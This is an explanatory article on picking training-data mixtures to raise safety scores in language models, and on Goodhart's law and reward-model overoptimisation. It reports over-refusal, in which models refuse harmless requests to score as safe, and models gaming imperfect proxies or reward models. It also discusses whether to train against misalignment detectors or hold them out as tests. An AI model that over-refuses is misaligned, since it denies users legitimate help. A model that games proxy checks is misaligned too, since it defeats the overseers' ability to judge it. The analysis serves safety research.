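# Choosing training-data mixtures to improve a safety measure, and when optimising a proxy fails

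## The choice of training data and the safety measures used to judge it

The make-up of a large language model's training text affects how safely the model behaves as well as what it knows. Developers decide how much of each kind of text to use, such as web prose, code, medical questions, and examples of an assistant declining a dangerous request. A set of these proportions is called a mixture. Developers can choose a mixture by judgement or search for a good one automatically, but a search needs a number to improve. No number fully measures safe behaviour, so the search has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the developers want. Optimising the mixture may therefore raise the proxy without making the model safer.

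In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two general chat models of about 8 billion parameters on some 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from an online consultation site. Many of the doctors' answers are poor examples for a chatbot to learn from. In one, a doctor tells a patient with a swollen neck 36 hours after a partial root canal that there is no need to postpone a flight, and gives exact doses of an antibiotic and two painkillers. A language model graded all the answers for patient safety on a five-point scale and put only 27.68% in the two safest grades. The team had the same model rewrite 45,000 answers more cautiously, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites.

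The team then had to choose ρ, the probability of drawing each training example from a safety-oriented set rather than from 50,000 unscreened conversations. It kept the number of training steps fixed and judged the results on two benchmarks. HealthBench scores the medical quality of answers against criteria that physicians wrote. PatientSafetyBench contains 466 short patient queries, and its "safe rate" is the percentage of responses that a judge model places in the two safest of five grades.

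| Share of safety data (ρ) | Safe rate, Llama | Safe rate, Qwen | Health score, Llama | Health score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98 | 69.74 | 19.94 | 33.46 |
| 0.25 | 42.71 | 71.89 | 20.51 | 33.89 |
| 0.50 | 55.58 | 78.54 | 21.28 | 34.20 |
| 0.75 | 64.16 | 82.62 | 20.10 | 33.19 |
| 1 | 74.68 | 86.27 | 19.80 | 33.02 |

Both health scores peak at an even split, while the safe rate keeps rising up to ρ = 1. A team that looked only at the safe rate would therefore choose ρ = 1 and lose at most about one and a half points of health score. That loss seems small, but whether it is worth accepting depends on what the safe rate measures.

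The choice of training data matters a good deal in this domain. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two starting points above, gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them. A medically specialised relative, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, did so for 61.2%, and a different medical fine-tune of the Llama model did so for 4.8%. These models differ in more than their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training mixture, but it suggests that medical training need not reduce safety much.

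### Training stages and the three kinds of choice

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge and varied corpus. The largest of the fully open models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for that model. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised material with general text.

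Post-training covers the remaining stages. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in the medical example, trains the model on example prompts and responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. In reinforcement training, the model produces its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order of these stages varies. For example, the K2 Team put its largest model through reinforcement training first and supervised fine-tuning last.

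The training stage largely determines how a developer can search for a good mixture. A complete run of the medical method, including data selection and final fine-tuning, took Shi and colleagues about 7 to 8 hours on a single graphics processor, so trying five mixtures is easy. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes too much compute to repeat for each mixture, so the developer must predict the result using a method that needs less compute.

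At any stage the developer can adjust the proportions of whole sources. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, set out the usual notation. Suppose there are n sources. A mixture is a list of weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), none of them negative, with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, and training draws from source i with probability wᵢ. In the medical example n = 2 and w = (ρ, 1 − ρ). Write θ(w) for the model that results from training with mixture w, and M for a safety measure, a number computed from a model's behaviour, oriented so that higher is safer. The problem is then:

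choose w to maximise M(θ(w)).

This is a bilevel optimisation, in which one problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is training, which finds the θ that minimises the weighted average loss w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ), where Lᵢ is the average error on source i. Computing M for a new w requires a new training run. Chen and colleagues write the outer goal as a low loss on held-out text, the normal aim in pretraining. For safety work, M replaces that loss.

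Weighting individual examples gives finer control than weighting whole sources. Selection is the special case where the kept examples share equal weight and the rest get zero. Many selection methods first let the weights vary smoothly, a step known as continuous relaxation. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that in general neither selection nor source weighting can reproduce the other. Suppose there are two sources of a hundred documents each. Selection can remove one bad document from the first source, whereas source weighting can only change the weight of the whole source. But source weighting can make every document in the first source count twice as much as every document in the second, which selection can't do because it gives all kept documents the same weight.

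The choice of individual examples can matter a great deal. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on seven ordinary tasks and added safety examples amounting to 1%. The model still complied with 59.23% of harmful requests on average when the safety examples were chosen at random, but with only 13.70% when they were chosen to fill gaps in its existing refusals. A search over the proportion alone could not have distinguished these two datasets.

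Developers can also weight competing objectives, such as a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for harm. Xu and colleagues don't count this as data allocation, which is right when both objectives apply to the same response. The distinction is less clear when the objectives are the same kind of loss on different data. Shi and colleagues define ρ as a weight on two losses and then implement it as a sampling probability, which gives the same update on average. In this notation, w can stand for source proportions, example weights or objective weights.

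### What the safety measures count

The most common safety measure M is based on the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that a model carries out, so a lower rate is safer. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how more efficient ways of running a model affect refusals, computes this rate in a typical way. It sends the model 472 harmful requests, uses a classifier to label each response safe or harmful, and reports the harmful share.

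The attack success rate depends on both the requests and the judge. In an earlier evaluation, a category called "political activities" had the highest rate, above 80%, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that complying with those prompts was hardly harmful. Judges can also be wrong. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), researchers ran a yes-or-no jailbreak judge on plainly harmless prompts, where any positive is a mistake, and it reported a successful attack on 61% to 70% of them. On harmful prompts, the success rate it reported was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting the absence of a refusal, and the researchers declined to report an attack success rate.

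*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes in passing that refusing every prompt drives attack success to zero. A model that answered every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would also score very well on PatientSafetyBench, where a refusal belongs in the safest grade. It would presumably beat the 86.27% that Qwen reached with safety data alone, yet it would be useless to a patient. Such an extreme case would be obvious on HealthBench, since a bare refusal satisfies almost none of the physicians' criteria, but a milder drift towards refusal would be harder to distinguish from a slight loss of medical knowledge. Shi and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because most of their models' responses fell in the second-safest grade, which covers cautious general information, and relatively few were refusals.

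Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, must be measured separately. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the proportion of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or in part. It finds that the rate is consistently higher on XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words, than on everyday user queries, so the choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones.

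*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares many models and finds that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones near the boundary, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of the harmless boundary questions. Changing the training mixture can produce the same effect within one project. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts behind its refusal examples from 50 to 465 without changing the amount of general data. General data's share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

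Two further kinds of test check whether an improvement extends beyond the measure that guided the search. One is a held-out benchmark, which played no part in the optimisation. The other is a behavioural audit, which is more open-ended. An auditor, often another model, holds a conversation of several turns with the model being tested and invents situations that may provoke the unwanted behaviour. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way and uses a separate judge model to score the transcripts.

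### The chain of substitutions

Between the intended property and the quantity a computer actually optimises there are usually several substitutions, and each can fail separately.

In the medical case, the developers want a model that does not harm patients, and they use PatientSafetyBench as a proxy for that. Its queries are single messages in English, whereas a worried patient asks follow-up questions, leaves things out and pushes back. The responses are also judged by a model instead of a clinician. The judge model and a clinician agreed on 88.8% of 480 sampled responses, which is decent, but agreement ranged from 82.5% to 97.5% depending on which fine-tuned model had written the responses. This variation can distort a ranking of the models.

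The selection method of Shi and colleagues looks for example weights that give a low loss on the clinician-reviewed answers, so it does not optimise the benchmark either. A low loss means that the model assigns high probability to each successive token of those answers. Loss is convenient because it changes smoothly as the weights change and needs no judge. But a model can assign higher probability to the approved wording and still produce something else when it writes freely. Minimising loss on safe answers also does not directly penalise an unsafe answer to a question outside the set. Xu and colleagues conclude more generally that a good result from a proxy-based method tests the proxy, the selection rule and the training procedure together, so it does not establish that the proxy tracks the real objective.

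In pretraining, small models also stand in for large ones. Xu and colleagues write that a mixture found this way "must transfer twice", from the mixtures somebody tried to those nobody tried, and from small trial runs to full size. The K2 Team faced the second problem when choosing among three candidate mixtures. When the team trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture richest in instruction-style data scored best on 13 benchmarks, nearly all of them capability tests. But the team's forecast for a model of about 31 billion parameters ranked that mixture last. The team followed the forecast, so nobody has trained the rejected mixture at full size to check the reversal.

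The errors can compound. A mixture might lower the loss on safe text in a small model but not in a large one, and leave the benchmark score flat. Or it might lower the loss in both models and improve the benchmark score, yet change nothing for users. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise it, applies at each of these steps.

### What a fair test needs

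The first requirement is a simple baseline. Chen and colleagues report that equal sampling from every source, and sampling in proportion to each source's size, remain strong competitors to elaborate methods. For data selection, the natural baseline is a random subset of the same size. In the medical study, fine-tuning Llama on all 25,000 candidate examples gave a safe rate of 57.30%. The 20,000 examples that the optimised selector chose raised it by 12 points to 69.31%, but 20,000 random examples gave 62.88%, so nearly half of the gain came without any selection. Random deletion leaves the share of risky examples unchanged on average, so the random subset's 5.6-point gain must come from shorter training, chance or both.

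Shi and colleagues used one random seed, and several would help to separate real differences between methods from noise. With 466 queries and a safe rate near 60%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Rerunning a model without retraining it also adds noise. *SafeStart* reran unchanged models with the prompts in a different order, and the attack success rate moved by up to 2.75 points. The optimised selector's lead over the next-best method, 4.64 points on Llama and 3.00 on Qwen, is therefore only suggestive. Comparisons between methods also need matching conditions. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *DataFlex*, a common training framework, partly so that rival data methods could share seeds, data splits and metrics.

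A safety benchmark can influence training even when its questions are held out. The medical team kept PatientSafetyBench's questions out of training, but the instructions for rewriting the doctors' answers followed that benchmark's five risk categories. The models were therefore trained on answers shaped by the same categories used to test them. Some of the improvement may still be real, since the categories are sensible, but a benchmark with different categories would provide better evidence.

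A held-out test stops being independent once someone uses it to choose between methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improve scores on safety benchmarks. They used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then counted it as validation data and kept the Petri audit as the final test. They also note that the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. The same bias applies to the best of 150 mixtures. When their agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

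Capability and over-refusal need separate checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner disqualified any method that left the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. In summarising that work, Anthropic wrote that one reason to check capability is that safety training might make models refuse tasks more often. But a model can pass all three tests and still refuse to tell a patient which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because nothing in a mathematics problem sounds risky. To detect this, evaluators need to give both the baseline and optimised models harmless questions that sound risky.

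## What theory says about optimising an imperfect measure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. A developer can't tell from either version how far they can optimise a measure, or whether optimising it too far does harm or merely stops helping.

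To make the law precise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give each candidate two numbers. A candidate might be a model trained on one particular mixture. It has a true value G on the goal and a score M on the proxy. The discrepancy ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the difference between them, so

M = G + ξ,

and a positive ξ means that the proxy overrates the candidate. Optimising then means keeping only the candidates whose M exceeds some threshold m, and raising m. The theory concerns what happens to the average G of the candidates that remain.

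### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the true score G and the error ξ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their sum, the proxy score M, has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best proxy score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. G and ξ contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of a high proxy score comes from G, and the winner's expected true score is about 1.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables: G's average share of a high proxy score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

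Selection still helped, since a random candidate would average 0, though a developer who could see G directly would get 2.51. Reporting 3.55 as the winner's quality would be a mistake. The winner would average 1.77 on a second test with its own independent error, so a drop on a fresh benchmark is normal even when the search has done no damage. Searching 10,000 candidates helps a little more, raising the expected proxy score to about 5.45 and the expected true score to about 2.72. Gains on an independent test flatten in this example too, so when audit gains flatten in a benchmark search, that alone is not a sign of harm.

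Suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution instead of a normal one. This distribution also has a single central hump, but its density falls only as 1/x² far from the centre, so very large errors are uncommon but not negligibly rare. The winner's expected true score peaks at about 0.45 with around six candidates. It falls to about 0.06 with 100 candidates, and for larger searches it is roughly 2π divided by the number of candidates. Among 100 Cauchy errors the largest is typically about 46, whereas G rarely exceeds 3, so the candidate with the largest error gets the top score almost regardless of its quality. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice because its variance is infinite, but it shows that searching more candidates can itself make the result worse.

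### Four regimes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold on M rises.

| Regime | Average goal among the selected candidates | Correlation of goal and proxy among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
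| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The normal example is benign because the average goal keeps rising, even as M becomes less useful for ranking the few candidates left. The Goodhart effect disappears altogether only if the goal G has a heavier tail than the error ξ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both follow power laws and ξ has the thinner tail, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates approaches 1, because a very high M nearly always comes from a very high G.

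The Cauchy example is weak. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal among selected candidates returns to the average of the unselected pool. The developer ends up with nothing to show for the search. They also prove a converse: if the error is independent, its tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without bound. Exponential errors lie on the border. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the average goal climbs to a plateau and stays there. (Their own terms differ slightly. They call a case strong as soon as the correlation among top candidates turns negative, which includes some cases that are weak in the table.)

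El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for a bounded goal with power-law errors. If the goal and proxy have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, selecting more tightly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions. In one of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, selection becomes counterproductive only at about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule of thumb gives a limit of about one in 256. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies.

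All these results assume that a candidate's error has nothing to do with its quality. In safety work it often does. If the goal includes usefulness, for instance, a model that refuses everything combines a very low goal with a very large error. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such dependence. With normal variables the outcome stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The average goal among selected candidates grows in proportion to the threshold, at the rate

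(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ)).

In a second example, candidates with a low goal tend to have the largest errors, and the errors are heavy-tailed. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, which is the strong regime. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this construction a large error is then stronger evidence of a low goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a worse case, in which the average goal goes to minus infinity even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Checking the proxy for bias and spread would not reveal the problem.

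Most safety measures are percentages, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded proxy prevents the catastrophic version of the effect in their setting. This is only partly reassuring, because if M can't exceed 100 but the goal G has a long tail of very bad outcomes, the error ξ = M − G has a long tail too and is largest for the candidates a developer most wants to avoid. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility and call it somewhat speculative, since goal and error are then dependent and most of their theorems no longer apply. It seems the most relevant case for safety, as it would include a model that passes every benchmark question but very occasionally does something disastrous.

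### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Reinforcement learning, instead of picking from a fixed pool, changes a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) step by step towards higher proxy reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason why the true reward often rises at first and falls later. The paper describes each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the achievable policies fill a solid shape with flat faces in that space.

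In a two-dimensional version, true reward increases to the north and proxy reward to the north-east. An agent that climbs the proxy heads north-east, which also raises its true reward, until it meets a wall that runs one step south for every two steps east. Moving south-east along the wall still raises the proxy, because two steps east outweigh one step south, but it lowers the true reward.

The remedy is to stop optimising early. If the developer can put an upper bound θ on the angle between the true and proxy directions, the agent should stop once the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the example θ is 45°, so the cut-off is 71% of the steepest rate. Moving along the wall yields only 32% of that rate, so the agent stops when it reaches the wall.

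Karwowski and colleagues tried this on small simulated problems such as grid worlds, with proxies at varying angles to the true reward. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gives up this much because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. If the developer's bound on θ is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

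The possible mixtures of n sources also form a flat-sided shape, with a single source at each corner. If a safety measure were linear in the proportions, a search could always finish at a corner, as it would have for the safe rate in the medical example. But training results are not generally linear in the proportions (the health scores in that example were not), so the guarantee doesn't carry over to mixtures. A slowing gain in the proxy is still a reason to check the goal by some other means.

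Maier, Maier and David (2025) object in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they consider the strong regime the plausible default for heavily optimised general-purpose AI. They are right about the breaking point if the developer knows nothing about the discrepancy. But a developer can reverse a change to the data mixture, so it may be enough to run a better, more expensive test at intervals and return to an earlier mixture when the result gets worse. Their claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which state conditions but don't establish how often real proxies meet them.

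### The 2022 reward-model experiments

The standard measurements of over-optimisation in language models come from Gao and colleagues. A reward model is a network that scores responses, usually after training on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so the team used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model's score served as G. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

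They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, much as in the selection example. The other method was reinforcement learning. The team measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

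- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it. Both values differ by method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Independent normal errors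 can't produce the decline in the gold score, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses that move outside the range on which the proxy learned. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so past the point where length helps.

The gold model was still a model, so the experiments leave out any gap between its scores and what people want. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. A developer therefore can't avoid overoptimisation by removing the separate reward model. Correcting for response length, a plausible cause, didn't fix the problem either and may have made it worse.

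Kwa and colleagues weakened the case for the KL penalty. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by very occasionally producing a response that the proxy vastly overrates. Its true reward need not improve at all. They then looked for such tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. An adversarial search for overrated text also found little to exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a large KL divergence from the original model. These two proxies therefore didn't seem vulnerable to this failure. The optimisation method also matters, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe version of the failure for a class of moderately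 heavy tails, which does not include power laws such as the Cauchy.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. It implies that 500 times as many comparisons increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root, but both grow very slowly. Either way, the optimisation budget should grow only slowly as the information in the proxy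 increases.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which a fixed proxy would need an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences to be safe for an extremely capable agent. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results.

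### Whether a few proportions are safer than thousands of weights

These results are a reason to limit the search. Tuning five source proportions is a more limited search than tuning 5,000 example weights, so it should offer fewer ways to raise M through ξ alone.

A simple linear example shows when this is true. Suppose the search can move the model a fixed total distance in any of D independent directions. All D directions affect the error, but only k affect the goal, and the effects are random and similar in size. Moving in the direction that raises M fastest raises the goal by about k/√(k + D) and the error by about D/√(k + D). With k = 5 and D = 5, both rise by about 1.6, the same even split as in the selection example. With k = 5 and D = 5,000, the goal rises by 0.07 and the error by about 71, because nearly all of the movement is in directions that affect only the error.

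The argument fails if every new direction also affects the goal, because k then grows along with D, the split stays even, and the finer search gains more of both. This can happen with real data, as in the *DataRx* experiments, where the choice of individual safety examples mattered a lot. The sketch also assumes that every direction is equally powerful, but the weight on one example out of thousands usually barely moves the model. If the total error across all directions stays the same, splitting it more finely makes no difference.

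When a safety measure has a systematic error, changing a single proportion in the training data can be enough to exploit it. For example, adding more refusals may raise the safety score by making the model refuse everything that sounds alarming. Over-refusal in Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 rose after such a change. Restricting the search to a few proportions gives some protection against accidental errors but almost none against systematic ones.

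The number of proxy measurements in a search also matters. Training 30 models gives 30 scores, however many weights the search adjusts, and these amount to fewer than 30 independent draws because neighbouring mixtures tend to produce similar models. A method that follows the gradient of a validation loss gets information about every weight at every step, so it can fit the proxy, including its errors, much more closely. A better comparison of coarse and fine searches would therefore bring both to the same proxy score and then test the resulting models on a measure that neither search used.

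### Training on a proxy or keeping it as a test

Developers disagree about how to use a reasonable test for alignment, which here means that a model really has the intended behaviour. They can build the test into training, as a penalty or a source of data, or keep it out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a worked example to argue for keeping a misalignment test out of training. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A developer who trains fresh models until one passes gets those odds. Now suppose that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model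 that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Training against the test will probably find that change, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the post acknowledges that the estimate for training against the test is a judgement about how training behaves.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a loosely analogous economic question, whether a prediction algorithm should learn its user's priorities during training or have them applied to its predictions afterwards. If building in the priorities makes further information less valuable to the learner, applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision problem, because training on them may discard distinctions that no later rule can recover. Building them in can be better when people find it hard to apply the right rule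 themselves. The main model covers predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't settle the alignment question, but it involves the same trade-off between shaping a system and keeping the means to judge it.

Repeated sampling also has limits. Accepting only models that score above a threshold is the kind of selection that Kwa and colleagues analyse. The 50% figure holds for a fixed pass mark, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, repeatedly raising the mark can push the benefit back towards zero. Keeping the test out of training stops training from creating new loopholes, but models that already exploit one remain in the pool. A weak test also adds little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

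The attempts may also be far from independent. One commenter on the post expects that either many alignment ideas will work or almost none will. In the extreme case, either all of a developer's models are aligned or none are. With the same 10% prior, one failure followed by one pass leaves the chance of alignment at 10%, because the two results cancel out. A hundred small variations on one training mixture would be closer to this case than to the original example.

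The strongest argument for training on the proxy is that it may produce more aligned models to begin with. Another commenter on the post points out that there is nothing special about the models a developer's existing objective produces. The final odds of alignment are the initial odds multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass the test than misaligned ones. Training on the test usually reduces this ratio, but it can raise the initial odds by more. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also lists iterating or even training against detectors as a possible use for them, which becomes more valuable as the detectors become more robust.

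The number of training runs the developer can afford can determine the outcome. The table uses the worked example's numbers and assumes that runs are independent. The developer must release a model, and releases the first one that passes or, if none does, the last one trained.

| Affordable runs | Chance that at least one model passes | Chance that the released model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
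| 3 | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |

Suppose that training on the test would raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 30% but make the test useless afterwards. Training on it would then be better for a developer who can do up to four training runs, and holding it out would be better with five or more. If training on the test wouldn't raise the share at all, holding it out would be better with two or more runs. A developer who can choose to release nothing has a reason to hold it out even with a single run, since a model that fails the test has only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

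This makes the training stage important for data mixtures. A team that is fine-tuning can usually reject several models, whereas a team pretraining a large one may get a single attempt and has more reason to put whatever it knows about safety into the data. Choosing a mixture by its benchmark score falls between the two uses. The models never train on the benchmark, but the search uses earlier scores to choose which mixtures to try next and usually aims for the highest score instead of a fixed pass mark. According to the post, ordinary validation also works this way and can overfit, but this is much less of a problem than training on the test.

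A developer with several proxies can train on some and hold back others. In the worked example, a model that passes two independent tests of the same quality has a 90% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% for one test. This works only if the tests make different mistakes. Two benchmarks that share a judge model, or that both count any refusal as safe, probably make the same ones.

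## Predicting good proportions from many small training runs

A team that can afford only one full pretraining run must choose the data mixture before it starts. Teams usually train many small models on different mixtures, score each one, and use the scores to predict which mixture would suit the large model.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) built their version of the procedure while developing the Olmo 3 models. In *Olmix*, they divide it into three steps. The developer first draws a set of mixtures at random and trains a small model on each, then fits a function that predicts the score from the proportions, and finally finds the proportions with the best predicted score and uses them in the large run. The fitted function can score a new mixture without a training run, so it replaces the compute-intensive inner problem and, as Chen, Miao and colleagues point out, reduces the two nested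 problems to one.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two sources, ordinary text and safety data, and s is the share of safety data. A handful of small trial runs give losses that fit these curves:

general loss = 2.0 + 0.5·exp(−3(1 − s))

safety loss = 1.5 + exp(−6s)

The safety loss falls fast at first, from 2.50 with no safety data to 1.80 at s = 0.2, and then levels off. The general loss rises slowly from 2.02 and reaches 2.50 when there is nothing but safety data. The sum of the two is lowest where their slopes cancel:

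1.5·exp(−3(1 − s)) = 6·exp(−6s)

This simplifies to exp(9s − 3) = 4, so s = (3 + ln 4)/9 ≈ 0.49. If the developer doubles the weight on the safety loss, the 4 becomes 8 and s rises to about 0.56. Each further doubling adds about 0.08. The developer can't determine the right weight from the trial runs, because it depends on how much general ability they would give up for safety.

The sum is also quite flat near its minimum. It stays within 0.02 of the best value between s = 0.4 and s = 0.6, so a modest error in the fitted curves raises the total loss only slightly. The same error could have a larger effect on behaviour if the model's tendency to refuse changes sharply somewhere in that range.

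### Fitting a function to the trial runs

In RegMix, the best-known regression method, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 512 small models on mixtures of 17 sources and fitted gradient-boosted decision trees to predict loss from the mixture. These trees add up many small yes-or-no rules and can fit almost any shape of curve. The method then uses them to score 100,000 candidate mixtures and averages the 128 with the lowest predicted loss, according to *RegMix-D* (2026), which extends the idea to mixtures that change during training. RegMix assumes that a mixture that ranks well for a small model also ranks well for a large one.

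Olmix uses a more rigid function. For each task i it predicts

loss on task i = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ·w),

where w is the list of proportions, Aᵢ holds one number per source, and cᵢ is a floor that no mixture can get below. Both curves in the worked example have this form. With m sources there are m + 1 numbers to estimate for each task, so the fit needs at least m + 1 runs, and Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend three times as many. That is nine runs for the worked example and 75 for the 24 web topics they studied. The decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit those topics well.

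They also found that a separate function for each task predicted results on new mixtures better (a correlation of 0.98) than a single function for the average (0.87). A developer who cares about safety would therefore probably do better to fit a separate function to the safety measure than to include it in an overall score.

A drawback of this rigid form is that, with two sources, the exponential can only rise or fall steadily as s changes. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning, the attack success rate on one safety dataset sometimes went back up as the share grew. They suspect that the model overfitted to the narrow set of risks in those examples. Someone who fitted a steadily falling curve would miss this increase and use too many safety examples.

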